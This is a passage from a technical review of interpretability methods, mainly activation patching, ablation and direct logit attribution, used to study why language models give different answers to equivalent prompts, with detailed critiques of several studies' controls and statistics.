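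How researchers combine the inputs also matters. In earlier versions of the study, Kirin compressed 24,576 hidden coordinates and a few surface features together, and the surface features got almost no weight. The combined probe therefore scored the same as one using only hidden states, which made the surface features look useless.

Difficulty does not fully explain the probe's performance, because when Kirin paired right and wrong answers to the same puzzle, the probe scored the right one higher in 74% of 73 held-out pairs, compared with 52% for the baseline. But a simple classifier that used only the words of the prompt and the first 48 tokens reached 75%. In most pairs, the wrong reply stated its answer sooner. In a larger set of 237 pairs, the probe was right in 76% of those where this happened and 52% of the others. It may therefore detect early signs in the text that an answer is coming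 soon. The same comparison gave no clear result on school mathematics (53%) or on a related version of the model (57%).

### From correctness to consistency

Confidence is as serious a problem for consistency probes as for correctness probes because it also helps predict consistency, as Kang and colleagues found. To control for it, a researcher could compare flips and non-flips that had the same margin between the original answer and the next most likely one. Confidence and consistency differ often enough for this to be practical. In Chauhan's test of Llama-3-8B on 115 questions about obscure subjects, about 28% of answers were consistent across samples but had low token probabilities, and 9% were inconsistent but had high ones.

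This control doesn't suit every kind of consistency. If an answer is a single token, the output probabilities fully determine how often repeated samples agree, so controlling for the whole distribution would remove the property the probe should predict. The control works better for consistency between answers to two wordings of a prompt, because the probabilities under one wording don't determine the answer under the other.

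A study of paraphrases can rule out difficulty by comparing rewordings of the same question that flip the answer with rewordings that do not. Yang and colleagues' set of paraphrased instructions for each sentence would be large enough for this test. Kang and colleagues' correlations between distance and agreement seem to avoid the problem, since each data point appears to average over the same set of questions. A study of repeated samples would need several wordings of each question, because a single prompt has only one semantic entropy.

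A probe may also be reading correctness, because right answers tend to be more stable. A probe that reads consistency should therefore work both among right answers alone and among wrong answers alone. Kirin's results suggest that the two properties are at least partly separate inside the model. Among puzzle answers that all the other samples agreed with, the probe still distinguished right from wrong with an AUROC of 0.69, though only 36 of those 1,855 answers were wrong.

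A baseline for the prompt's wording should cover the edit as well as the question, for example the number of words or layout features changed. For conversations like those He and colleagues studied, it should also include the number of turns and the earlier answers. Bedoui and colleagues tested a classifier that used only the prompt's words, and it beat their probes.

For repeated samples, some work has tested whether probes transfer. Kossen and colleagues reported that their entropy probes detected wrong answers on new datasets better than probes trained on correctness did. For flips between equivalent prompts, none of the probing studies described so far tests a probe on a second dataset without retraining or tries to predict one model's flips from another model's states. If the other model's states predicted the flips equally well, the probe would probably be detecting which questions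 and edits tend to cause flips across models.

Hidden knowledge has also not been tested across wordings. Gekhman and colleagues define knowledge as an average over all paraphrases of a question, but they used only one wording of each to save computation. Repeating their ranking on rewordings that change the model's answer would show whether the internal ranking changes too. If it stayed the same, the rewording would probably be affecting how the model produces an answer rather than the information the probe uses to rank the candidates.

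## Activation patching between equivalent prompts

Even a probe that passed all of these controls would only read the model's states. Activation patching tests whether a state affects the answer by copying it from one run into another. The method suits equivalent prompts because two wordings that lead to different answers provide the two runs it needs.

### The normalised effect

*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) describes activation patching as three runs of the same model. Suppose one wording of a question leads the model to the right answer and another leads it to a wrong one.

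1. In the donor run, the model receives the first wording, and the researcher saves its activations.
2. In the recipient run, the model receives the second wording, and the researcher records the output.
3. In the patched run, the model receives the second wording again, but the researcher replaces the activation at one site with the saved one. The site might be the last token's state after layer 12. The remaining layers then compute the output as usual.

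A common measure of the output is the right answer's lead, which is its logit minus the wrong answer's logit. The normalised effect of the patch is

effect = (lead_patched − lead_recipient) / (lead_donor − lead_recipient)

If the lead is +3 in the donor run, −1 in the recipient run and +2 after patching, the effect is (2 − (−1)) / (3 − (−1)) = 3/4 = 0.75. An effect of 0 means the patch left the lead unchanged, and an effect of 1 means it reproduced the donor's lead. The effect can also be below 0 or above 1.

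The effect alone doesn't show whether the answer flipped back. In this example, the right answer takes the lead once the effect exceeds 0.25. If the two leads had been +1 and −3, an effect of 0.75 would have produced only a tie. A study of answer flips therefore also needs to count how many answers the patch changes.

The formula is misleading when the two runs have almost the same lead. If the leads differ by 0.02, a patch that moves the lead by 0.02 gets an effect of 1, although the change hardly matters. *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts* (Abdelsalam, Peitek and colleagues, 2026), a study of misleading comments and names in program code, left out pairs whose leads differed by less than 0.1, then checked its results with limits of 0.05 and 0.25. This kind of filter tends to remove the pairs on which the model is most consistent. Patching can therefore help explain flips, but it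 does little to explain why other pairs get the same answer.

### Prompts of different lengths

Activation patching requires matching positions in the two runs, and for most paraphrases only the last tokens clearly correspond. Copying other states by token index would put one word's state in another word's place, and the output could change because of the mismatch alone.

One solution is to make only edits that preserve the token count. Abdelsalam and colleagues changed one or two places in each short program, for example "even" to "odd", and checked that all four of their models split both versions into the same number of tokens. *StateSwap*, which compares two framings of multiple-choice questions, instead puts padding tokens before the shorter instruction. This gives the question, options and last token the same positions in both prompts, though the words of the two instructions still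 don't match.

Strict matching reduces the amount of data. Scott, Pat and Liesaputra (2026), in *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs*, compared sentences that use one word in two senses. For Llama-3.2-3B, they measured distances on 166 pairs of unrelated senses but used only 74 for patching, which required the word to be at the same position in both sentences and the model's predictions to differ more. Matching also favours small edits, so patching by position covers a narrower range of changes than the free paraphrases Faghih and colleagues and Yu and colleagues used to study flips.

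### Two effects that need no discovery

Some large effects follow from the architecture and would appear in any transformer, whatever it had learned.

Above a given layer, the model computes the next token entirely from the states at that layer. If a researcher replaces those states at every position of the prompt with those from the donor run, the next-token probabilities must equal the donor's and the effect is 1, just as if the prompt itself had been changed. For a longer reply, the match is closest when the patch is at an early layer, because the reply's tokens also attend to the prompt's states below the patched layer, which still come from the recipient run.

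Replacing only the vectors at the edited word has the same result at the start of the network. If two aligned prompts differ in a single word, the vectors entering the first layer differ only at that word, so exchanging them turns one prompt into the other. A few layers later, attention has moved only part of the difference to other positions, and the effect usually stays close to 1.

Copying the last token's state at the final layer again gives an effect of 1, because that state determines the first token of the answer. In the layers just before the final one, little computation remains that could undo the patch.

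A study can therefore discover the depth at which influence passes from the edited word to the last token, and any positions it passes through on the way, but the start and end points themselves are not new findings.

### Between the edited word and the answer

Abdelsalam and colleagues mapped this route in CodeLlama-7B and in the instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. They wrote 45 short Python programs, each with one variant in which a comment or name contradicted the code and another in which the code itself had changed. Misleading comments and names don't change what a program prints, so they shouldn't change a model's answer about its output. Yet they reduced accuracy from 73–89%, depending on the model, to 33–64%. This drop overstates the problem in ordinary code, because the dataset includes only pairs that misled at least one of the models.

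The researchers then patched every layer at every position from the edit onwards, in both directions. The median best effect was 1.01 at the edited tokens, around layer 2, and 1.00 at the last token, around layers 23 to 26. The architecture guarantees both peaks, and their exact layers mean little because an effect that stays near 1 over many layers can reach its maximum at any of them.

Abdelsalam and colleagues call a token between the edited word and the last token a carrier if it has an effect of at least 0.3. Carriers had a median best effect of 0.52, usually around layers 10 and 11 in models with 28 or 32 layers. Half of the 720 comparisons had at most one carrier. In one program, the effect of changing "even" to "odd" appeared first at that word, then at the "0" in the code's test for even numbers, and finally at the last token. The architecture doesn't require this intermediate step,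 since an attention head could copy information directly from the edited word to the last token.

When the models instead wrote unit tests (short checks that a program returns the expected value), some of the tokens that carried the misleading comment's influence were in the text the models had already generated. Patching these tokens worked best around layers 11 to 13. A misleading comment can therefore affect a model's later output through the text the model has already written, as well as through the prompt.

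Scott and colleagues' results show how easily the copying effect can look like a finding. They patched the ambiguous word itself, for example "bank" in "The steep bank holds the water" and "The local bank holds my money", and counted how many of the ten most likely next tokens matched the donor's. Across GPT-2 Small, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-32B, the overlap was 23% to 41% in early layers, 56% to 79% in middle layers and 93% to 97% in late ones. The early values are roughly what one would expect without a patch, since the selected pairs could already overlap by up to 40%.

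Scott and colleagues must have read the predictions at the patched word, which explains why the late values are close to 100%. A patch after the last layer could not affect predictions at any other position, because no attention heads remain to carry the change there. The paper's patching score also becomes infinite when the output matches the donor's exactly. Scott and colleagues present the late effect as evidence that states which have become more similar still determine different predictions, which is true but would hold for any transformer. Only the rise in the middle layers depends on what these models have learned, because by then the word's state already contains much of the information that distinguishes the two contexts.

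The early peak that Van Koevering and Field (2026) report in *It's How You Ask* is harder to interpret. They had GPT-4 rewrite requests for emails, job applications and resignation letters in two styles, one with more of the hedges, tag questions and words like "we" that linguists associate with women's writing, and one with fewer. Human raters judged that 57 of 60 rewrites asked for the same task as the original. Van Koevering and Field replaced activations for the first style with those for the second in Llama-3.2-3B, which has 28 layers, using 1,034 pairs of prompts. They measured the change with the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is 0 when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they differ more.

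The divergence averaged 6.4 to 6.6 in layers 0 to 7, then fell to 5.9 at layer 15 and 5.4 at layer 22. Van Koevering and Field conclude that the early layers contribute most. But divergence at layer 22 was only 17% below the maximum, and the standard deviation across pairs was above 3 in the layers with the strongest effects. The paper doesn't specify which positions they patched or how they aligned prompts of different lengths. Patching all positions in aligned prompts would give the same divergence at every layer, while patching only the last position would normally give divergence that rises with depth. The reported divergence instead declines slowly, and mismatched tokens might have contributed to this.

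The measure also makes the result hard to interpret because it compares the patched output only with the recipient's. A divergence of 6.6 would result if one run were certain of a token to which the other gave a probability of 0.14%. Such a large change might mean that the patch moved the output to the donor's, or that it disrupted the model. The divergence between the two unpatched runs would provide a point of comparison. Without it, the peak in layers 0 to 7 is weak evidence about where phrasing takes effect.

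Copying the answer is less of a concern when the output of interest comes several tokens after the patched site. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) gave models the first line of a rhyming couplet and patched in states from a line with a different rhyme. The rhyming word came about eight tokens after the line break that ended the prompt, so patching the state at the line break could not directly copy the rhyme.

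In Gemma-3-27B, patching the last word of the line in early layers changed the rhyme, as expected from the architecture, but the effect dropped sharply around layer 30. At the same depth, patching the line break began to change the rhyme, and at layer 33 it produced the donor's rhyme in 63% of completions. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, patching the line break had almost no effect at any layer, although probes could decode the coming rhyme there. Patching therefore discovered a new location only in Gemma, where the effect moved from the word to the line break.

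Ma and Rui also looked for the components responsible for the handover. Patching single attention heads at the line break had no measurable effect, but patching the five heads that attended most strongly from the line break to the rhyme word produced the donor's rhyme in 46% of completions. This rose to 57% when they passed on only the difference that came from the rhyme word. Patching the residual stream, as Abdelsalam and colleagues did, can't identify individual components because it replaces all their contributions at once.

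### Asking for the right option or the wrong ones

StateSwap comes closest to patching specifically for consistency. It prompts Qwen-2.5-7B and GLM-4-9B to reason step by step and then identify either the correct options or the wrong ones. Both instructions should lead to the same final answer, but they set different tasks, so switching between them preserves the answer more clearly than the meaning. The test set has 4,607 English questions from 17 subjects and 1,015 Chinese questions on medicine.

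Each prompt ends with an extra token that the models never saw in training. The token has no meaning of its own, but attention heads can gather information from the rest of the prompt there. For each question, the researchers ran both framings and saved the states at this token. They then reran each framing, replacing the token's states in a chosen range of layers with those saved from the other framing.

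They measured how well the states at each layer separated the two framings on 50 other questions, and kept every layer with at least 80% of the maximum separation. These were layers 11 to 20 of 28 in Qwen and 21 to 40 of 40 in GLM. In a check on 1,000 questions, most of Qwen's best-separated layers were again between 11 and 20. GLM's range includes the final layer, so the exchange necessarily copies the donor's first token, but that token isn't the answer, which comes only after the written reasoning.

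The table gives percentages before and after the exchange. StateSwap reports the accuracies and the overlap, and the last column follows from them.

| Model and questions | Accuracy, asked for right options | Accuracy, asked for wrong options | Overlap | Right under only one framing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, general | 65.5 → 66.5 | 65.4 → 66.3 | 75.5 → 76.6 | 18.3 → 17.6 |
| Qwen, medical | 77.1 → 80.3 | 74.4 → 77.5 | 78.1 → 81.6 | 18.6 → 16.0 |
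| GLM, general | 66.5 → 69.2 | 68.7 → 72.4 | 73.0 → 78.2 | 21.1 → 17.3 |
| GLM, medical | 75.9 → 76.8 | 73.5 → 77.9 | 78.7 → 82.5 | 17.8 → 14.9 |

The overlap score is the number of questions that the model gets right under both framings, divided by the number it gets right under at least one. It rises with accuracy even if the number of conflicts stays the same. For example, a model that gets 40 questions right under both framings and 20 under only one scores 40/60 = 0.67. If it then gets 60 right under both and still 20 under only one, it scores 60/80 = 0.75. The score also excludes questions that the model gets wrong under both framings, whether or not it picks the same wrong option.

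Accuracy explains only part of the gain. If s and e are the two accuracies and J is the overlap, the share of questions that are right under only one framing is

(s + e)(1 − J) / (1 + J)

This share fell in all four settings, by 0.7 to 3.8 percentage points. On the medical questions, the overlap rose from 78.1% to 81.6%, whereas the rise in Qwen's accuracy alone would have increased it to 78.9%.

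The accuracies partly measure consistency, because the study used two wordings of each instruction and counted a question as correct only if the model answered it correctly under both. Accuracy could therefore rise because the model's answers under the two wordings agreed more often.

It is less clear what the exchange transfers. Both accuracies rose in every setting. If the states fully determined the answers, the two framings would have swapped answers, so their accuracies would have traded places and the overlap would have stayed the same. The accuracies may have risen because each patched run combines information from both prompts, much as a vote between them would. On the medical questions, voting among the four unpatched runs gave 80.2% accuracy for Qwen and 78.9% for GLM. Voting among the four patched runs gave 81.6% and 79.5%, gains of about 14 and 6 questions out of 1,015. A more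 direct test of transfer would be to check how often a patched run gives its donor's answer.

Several controls rule out simpler explanations. When the researchers ranked the four option letters directly, adding the extra token changed the number of correct medical answers by at most three in either model. After the exchange, replies remained fairly similar to the unpatched ones, with a median similarity of 0.88 out of 1. The median fell to 0.66 when they replaced the states with zeros and to 0.62 with randomly drawn states from the same layers. Without the extra token, exchanging the states of the last ordinary token had less effect, with a median of 0.98. When they placed the extra token before the options or before the whole question, over 95% of the replies were incoherent or unusable.

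These scores compare the text of replies, not their answers, so they don't show which replacements improve agreement. The randomly drawn states are also a harsh comparison because the researchers drew them separately for each layer, so a single patch could combine states from several questions. Exchanging states between the two wordings of the same instruction would be a better control. If that raised accuracy and overlap just as much, the gain would have little to do with the difference between asking for right and wrong options.

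StateSwap also provides little evidence that the middle layers are special. In a later comparison on Qwen, the average KL divergence between the original and patched outputs was 1.63 for layers 3 to 5, 1.49 for layers 11 to 20 and 1.64 for layers 25 to 28. Exchanging only layers 13 to 15 changed the output least, at 1.00. StateSwap selects layers 11 to 20 because the effects there varied less between questions. For the first token of a reply, only the highest exchanged layer matters, because replacing its state overwrites the effects of exchanges at lower layers. Those lower exchanges can affect only later tokens, which attend back to them. The experiment therefore supports a causal role for the state at the end of the prompt, but it doesn't identify the layer at which the framing begins to matter.

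### Choosing prompts, metrics and controls

Zhang and Nanda showed in 2023 how much patching results depend on the way the recipient run is created. Many researchers then created it by adding random noise to the vectors of key words. Zhang and Nanda compared this with replacing the words, for example "The Eiffel Tower" with "The Colosseum". When GPT-2 XL recalled facts, noise produced a clear peak in the patching effect in the MLP blocks around layer 16, while replacement produced a peak between a fifth and a half as high.

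Noise may put the model into states it never encounters in normal use. In another task, restoring the outputs of one group of attention heads recovered the full lead after a word replacement (1.04) but only half of it after noise (0.49). Equivalent prompts avoid this problem because both are ordinary text.

Zhang and Nanda also recommend the difference in logits over the probability of the right answer, because probability can hide components that work against that answer. In one of their tests, the recipient run gave the right answer a probability of 0.03, so no patch could lower it by more than 0.03. Patching a head known to suppress the right answer lowered the probability by 0.022, too little for the head to stand out from the others, but it did stand out in the difference in logits. The study of sycophantic agreement described earlier showed that such heads matter for consistency.

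Patching several layers at once can exaggerate a peak. When Zhang and Nanda patched groups of three, five or ten neighbouring MLP blocks, the highest effect was 1.4 to 1.75 times the sum of the single-block effects. They advise starting with single layers.

Even with well-chosen prompts and metrics, a patch can change the answer by disrupting the model. Suppose a patch only erases the model's preference, making the lead 0. With the earlier leads of +3 and −1, its effect is (0 + 1) / 4 = 0.25 in one direction and (0 − 3) / (−4) = 0.75 with donor and recipient reversed. The two effects of such a patch add up to 1 for any pair of leads, so their average is 0.5. An effect of about one half in both directions, such as the carriers' median of 0.52, therefore doesn't prove that the patch transferred an answer. Disruption is less likely in that case than with noise, because the donor state comes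 from the same token of an almost identical program.

Two controls can separate transfer from disruption. One replaces the state with a vector of zeros, which removes the information at the site without adding any. The other uses the state from an unrelated prompt, which is realistic but carries no information about this question. If either control moves the lead as far as the real donor does, the effect doesn't depend on what the donor state contains. For answer flips, a third control uses a donor paraphrase that produced the same answer as the recipient. Patching from that donor should leave the answer unchanged.

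The number of prompt pairs limits the precision of the estimates more than the number of completions does. Ma and Rui sampled 20 completions for each of five pairs, and at layer 33 the share with the donor's rhyme ranged from 40% to 90% across pairs. They estimated the uncertainty by resampling whole pairs, which gave an interval of 48% to 78% around the average of 63%. Treating the 100 completions as independent would have made the interval too narrow.

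## Ablating attention and MLP blocks

To find out whether an attention block or an MLP block causes an answer flip, researchers can ablate a single block or calculate how much its output adds to each answer's score (direct logit attribution). Patching the residual stream can't distinguish between the two types of block.

### Removing a block's output

A block's output for a prompt x can be split into its average over some set of reference prompts and the rest:

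o(x) = μ + δ(x)

Zero ablation replaces o(x) with zeros, which removes both μ and δ(x). Mean ablation replaces it with μ, which removes only δ(x), as *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) explains. The later layers were trained on states that include μ, so zero ablation may make them fail for reasons unrelated to the missing information.

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two ways ablation does damage. It deletes information about the prompt, and the replacement value can also pass false information to later layers. To isolate the first effect as far as possible, they replaced each component's output with the constant that did the least damage. They tested this on GPT-2 small with sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to". For the median component, the best constant did 11.1% as much damage as zeros and 33.0% as much as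 the component's mean output. All three replacements delete the same information, so most of the damage from zero ablation typically came from inserting zeros rather than from losing information.

According to *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024), mean ablation preserves whatever stays constant across the reference prompts, which helps to isolate a narrow task. In a study of consistency, however, this can hide the cause. For example, if every reference prompt separates list items with spaces, μ includes the block's usual response to spaces, and mean ablation leaves that response in place.

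### Direct logit attribution

Direct logit attribution requires no intervention. The final state is the sum of all the components' outputs, so the right answer's lead over the wrong one is also a sum, with one term for each component c (plus one for the initial token vector):

d_c = (u_right − u_wrong) · o_c / s

Here o_c is the component's output at the last token, u_right and u_wrong are the output matrix's vectors for the right and wrong answers, and s is the scale that the final normalization used in that run. A positive d_c means the component's output directly favours the right answer.

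The method misses every effect that passes through a later block. *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023) examined how DeepMind's Chinchilla model chooses a letter in multiple-choice questions and found that direct contributions matched the effects of patching "only somewhat". One head in layer 24 had a large effect almost entirely because later heads used its output to find the correct letter.

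Attribution can also credit a component with a contribution that later blocks cancel. Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, found a head in the first layer of a four-layer model whose output six later heads almost completely erased. For the prompt "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", attribution indicated that this head favoured "bottom" over "top". This result stayed the same when they fed the head unrelated text, so it did not depend on the prompt.

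Layers in larger models routinely cancel some of each other's output. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared the outputs of neighbouring layers in seven model families. In five of them, including Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen2, each layer tended to reverse part of what the previous one had added. The average cosine similarity between neighbouring outputs was about −0.2, where 0 means unrelated directions and −1 means opposite ones. The reversal was larger when the previous layer's output was larger.

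Suppose a block adds 2.0 to the right answer's lead and the next layer subtracts 1.5 in response. Attribution gives the block a score of 2.0, but ablating it also removes that subtraction, so the lead falls by only 0.5. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) found this kind of gap in a model with 7 billion parameters. On most prompts and in most layers, ablation had a smaller effect than attribution suggested, partly because later layers compensated for the ablated one (self-repair).

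### Four methods on the same answer flips

Han, Rizk and Santosh (2026), in *Fragile Reasoning*, applied the logit lens, activation patching, zero ablation and a measure of their own to the same kind of answer flip. They made 677 pairs of equivalent prompts from school mathematics problems in the GSM8K test set, replacing the characters' names in 341 pairs and rewriting numbers in 336, for example "$5" as "5 dollars". They counted a flip only when a model solved the original and failed on the variant. They patched and ablated only the first 60 flips for each model.

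| | Mistral-7B | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flips, all pairs (%) | 45.1 | 33.5 | 28.8 |
| Flips, new names (%) | 27.3 | 23.5 | 18.2 |
| Flips, new number format (%) | 63.1 | 43.8 | 39.6 |
| First divergence in flips / other pairs (layer) | 9.1 / 11.6 | 13.0 / 14.7 | 17.2 / 19.5 |
| Amplification index in flips / other pairs | 0.616 / 0.545 | 0.548 / 0.511 | 0.500 / 0.472 |
| Flips that patching recovers (of 60) | 3 | 43 | 0 |
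| Attention blocks whose removal recovers the answer (average per flip) | 1.13 | 5.78 | 1.75 |
| MLP blocks whose removal recovers the answer (average per flip) | 0.78 | 4.95 | 2.15 |
| Flips that the best repair fixed (%) | 5.2 | 12.2 | 7.2 |

The flip rates are high for such small edits. Mistral flipped on 63.1% of the number pairs, so it must have solved at least 63.1% of the originals and at most 36.9% of the variants. Some of these flips could be grading errors. If a prompt with "5 dollars" leads a model to write "18 dollars" instead of "$18", a strict comparison might reject a right answer. Han and colleagues don't describe how they compared answers. They also don't count changes from wrong to right, so the rates don't measure the drop in accuracy or the full amount of inconsistency.

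The first divergence is the earliest layer at which the logit lens gives different top tokens for the two prompts. It came about two layers earlier in flips than in other pairs, and the difference was statistically significant in all three models. But it barely helps to predict which pairs will flip, with AUROCs of 0.579 for Mistral, 0.540 for Llama-3 and 0.605 for Qwen. (The paper also lists an effect size of 0.451 for Llama-3, which would normally correspond to an AUROC of 0.73 and doesn't fit the 0.540.)

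The amplification index measures how steadily the two prompts' predictions move apart after they first diverge. If Δ_ℓ is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the lens's predictions at layer ℓ (0 when they are identical), ℓ₀ is the first divergence layer and L is the last layer, then

index = (number of steps from ℓ₀ to L at which Δ rises) / (L − ℓ₀)

A small rise in divergence adds as much to the index as a large one. In Qwen's flips the index averaged 0.500, so the divergence rose at only half of the steps on average and did not grow steadily. The index predicted flips better than the first divergence did in Mistral (0.679) and Llama-3 (0.593), but worse in Qwen (0.560).

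Both comparisons mix number edits with name changes. By the published rates, number edits account for about 212 of Mistral's 305 flips (70%) and 124 of the 372 other pairs (33%). If number edits change the lens's predictions earlier than new names do, flips would appear to diverge earlier even if divergence were unrelated to flipping. The other pairs also include problems that the model failed in both versions, not just those it solved in both. Comparing flips only with pairs that the model solved in both versions, separately for each kind of edit, would fix both flaws.

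### Patching recovers nothing, ablation recovers half

In Qwen, patching recovered none of the 60 flips at any layer, but removing a single MLP block recovered 29 of them, and removing a single attention block recovered 24. Han and colleagues conclude that the sensitivity in Qwen is spread across both layers and components, so no single patch can undo it.

This explanation conflicts with the description of the patch, which restores the original prompt's states wherever the two prompts differ. In well-aligned prompts, such a patch has almost its full effect in the first few layers, so it should recover nearly all 60 flips in every model, however widely the later processing is spread. Even the 43 flips recovered in Llama-3 are fewer than expected.

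A technical cause seems more likely. Both kinds of edit can shift later words to new positions, and Han and colleagues don't explain how they aligned the prompts. Their recovery score could also favour Llama-3 because it focuses on the answer token. Llama models have single tokens for numbers such as 14, while Qwen2.5 writes them digit by digit.

The ablation result has a separate problem, which is the number of attempts. A flip counts as recovered if removing the block at any one layer gives the right answer. If each removal succeeded by accident with probability q, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in L layers would be

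1 − (1 − q)^L

For q = 2% and L = 32, this is 1 − 0.98³² = 0.48, so nearly half of all cases would count as recovered even if no block contributed to the error. The 2% is only an illustration, and the result is close to Qwen's 29 out of 60 by coincidence. Nobody has measured the accidental rate for these models, so the number of real recoveries is unknown.

The averages in the table show that successes were concentrated in certain problems. Qwen averaged 2.15 successful MLP removals per flip, or 129 in total, all within 29 of the 60 problems. That is an average of four or five blocks for each of the 29. For Llama-3, the same calculation gives an average of more than six MLP blocks for each of the 46 problems that MLP ablation recovered. If removing any one of six blocks restores the answer, it is hard to attribute the error to a particular block. The right and wrong answers may have been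 nearly tied in these problems, so that many kinds of disturbance could change the result.

Han and colleagues also note that successful removals began early in Qwen, at layer 3.9 on average for MLP blocks. But the more removals succeed, the earlier the first one tends to be. If four or five successes were placed at random among 28 layers, the first would fall at about layer 4 or 5, counting from 0.

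A search that keeps changing a model's answer until it is right will succeed on most multiple-choice questions, whether or not the skipped layers caused the original error. In *Skip a Layer or Loop it?*, Li, Li and Zhou (2025) searched for layers to skip or repeat on each question and checked every attempt against the right answer. The base version of a Llama-3 model with 3 billion parameters scored 20.8% on a set of hard science questions, which is no better than guessing, since most of the questions have four options. When the search could only skip layers, it found a version of the model that answered correctly for 75.6% of the questions. When it could also repeat layers, it found one for 98.2%.

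*Skip a Layer or Loop It?* (2026), a later paper with almost the same title, includes the kind of baseline missing here. On the easiest of five levels of mathematics problems, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct was right 48.9% of the time with one random sample. With all its layers in place, it reached 65.2% when a correct answer in any of five samples counted. The paper's method of choosing layers reached 74.5% in five attempts, so its advantage over repeated sampling alone was only about nine points.

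For answer flips, a baseline could replace each block's output with a random vector of the same size and count how many answers return to the original. It would also be useful to remove the same block while the model processes the original wording. If a block causes the flip, removing it should correct the answer to the variant and leave the answer to the original wording unchanged.

### Localized, distributed and entangled failures

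Han and colleagues derive three types of failure from these results. A failure is localized if patching recovers more than 50% of flips. If patching recovers less than 10%, the failure is distributed when attention ablation recovers more flips than MLP ablation, and entangled when it recovers fewer. Their example of a localized failure is Llama-3, of a distributed failure Mistral, and of an entangled failure Qwen.

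The gap between Llama-3 and the other two models is far too large to be due to chance, but its cause is uncertain for the reasons above. Until someone repeats the patching with aligned prompts, "localized" describes the patching results more than the model itself.

The evidence for distinguishing distributed from entangled failures is much weaker. The distinction depends on attention ablation recovering more flips than MLP ablation in Mistral (27 against 21) and fewer in Qwen (24 against 29). Even if MLP ablation in Qwen recovered every flip that attention ablation did, the five additional flips would give a p-value of 0.06 in a sign test, and less overlap would weaken the evidence further. Each type is also based on only one model, so a type of failure can't be told apart from a peculiarity of that model. The types apply to whole models rather than individual flips, so the 17 flips that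 patching didn't recover in Llama-3 also count as localized.

Han and colleagues tested the failure types by trying to repair the flips, either by fine-tuning a few layers or by adding a correction vector to the states. The best method fixed only 27 of 222 flips in Llama-3 (12%), 14 of 195 in Qwen (7%) and 16 of 305 in Mistral (5%). This order fits their prediction that localized failures are easiest to repair, but with only three models the match could be chance. They didn't try the same repairs at other layers, so the results don't show that choosing those layers helped.

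### Attention heads that name the task

The best evidence for attention comes from a study of individual heads. In *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) asked why some prompts for a task work better than others. They tested 13 models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families on 17 simple tasks, such as naming a country's capital or a word's opposite. Some prompts described the task in one of several wordings ("The capital city of Japan is"), and others gave examples ("Korea: Seoul; Japan:"). On opposites, the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B varied fourfold between prompts.

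One study applied the logit lens to the output of each attention head and found heads that produce a description of the task. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, head 25 in layer 16 produces words such as "cities" when the task is to name a capital and "companies" when it is to name a product's maker. The study defines a lexical task head as one that, in at least 10% of the prompts of one style, has at least one of its top ten words on a list of terms for the task. On average, 73% of these heads were the same whether the prompts used instructions or examples.

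Direct logit attribution would largely miss such heads, because "cities" adds little to the score of "Tokyo". They act through later heads that retrieve the answer. When Yang, Li and colleagues amplified the lexical task heads, more of the retrieval heads produced the right answer, and those heads also added more to that answer's score.

To test whether the heads matter, they averaged the heads' outputs over many prompts for a task, multiplied the average by a constant and patched it into a prompt that contained only "Japan:". This recovered between 10% and 90% of the performance, depending on the task. Outputs taken from prompts with instructions worked about as well as those from prompts with examples. Outputs from a related task, such as naming a country's currency, did not have the same effect even when patched into the same heads. This control makes it unlikely that the recovery was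 accidental, and Han and colleagues' ablations don't include a similar one.

The heads also help to explain failures. Prompts that led to right answers activated more of them, and more strongly, than prompts that led to wrong ones. This difference may come partly from how the researchers chose the heads, since they kept those that were consistently active in prompts with correct answers. In 14 of the 17 tasks, accuracy rose together with the number or strength of active heads as the number of examples in the prompt grew. When the researchers patched amplified averages from successful prompts into failed ones, they corrected some of the failures, which is stronger evidence that the heads help to explain them.

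Other failures occurred when a prompt suggested a second task. After the examples "Siri: Apple; Hwasong-6: North Korea", the model gave "America" as the maker of the Bluesmobile, a car built by Dodge. The heads for naming a maker were less active than with unambiguous examples, and those for naming a country were more active. This ambiguous prompt isn't equivalent to a clear one, because the second example can reasonably be read as naming the missile's country. Rewording an instruction is closer to the kind of change that should leave the answer the same.

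The amplified outputs may also exceed anything the model produces by itself. In a test with programming problems, moderate amplification of the heads for Python made the model switch from JavaScript to Python 90% of the time, but stronger amplification made it repeat the word "Python". The experiments therefore show that these heads can change the answer, but give less evidence about how much of the normal variation between prompts the heads account for.

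### A late MLP block that writes the count

On a counting task, the evidence points to MLP blocks. *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs* asks models how often "apple" appears in a list of ten apples. As described earlier, Llama-3.2-3B gave three different answers across five wordings of this instruction, and its state just before layer 26 of 28 didn't reliably indicate which answer it would give.

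The study applied the logit lens before and after each attention and MLP block to find which block writes the wrong answer. With the original wording, the top-ranked number was 10 before and after the attention block in layer 26, and 14 after the MLP block. In two smaller models that answer 8, an MLP block also wrote the wrong number late in the network, at layer 14 of 16 in Llama-3.2-1B and layer 24 of 28 in Qwen2.5-1.5B.

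The effect of the block in Llama-3.2-3B depended on the separator used in the list. With spaces between the words, the block added 1.75 to the wrong answer's lead over the right one. With commas, line breaks or vertical bars, it reduced that lead by 2.1 to 4.1, and the model answered correctly. None of these three separators helped Llama-3.2-1B. The paper contradicts itself about Qwen2.5-1.5B. Its main results show that commas restored the right count, but it later reports a test in which no separator did.

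Changing the wording of the instruction had a less consistent effect. With one rewording that produced the right answer, the MLP block at layer 26 still favoured 14 by 1.06. That is only 0.69 less than with the original wording, so the rest of the network must also have affected the answer. With another, the leading number was 8 both before and after this block, but the model answered 10, so a later component must have produced that answer. The block's response therefore depends on the state that reaches it, and the block doesn't determine the answer alone.

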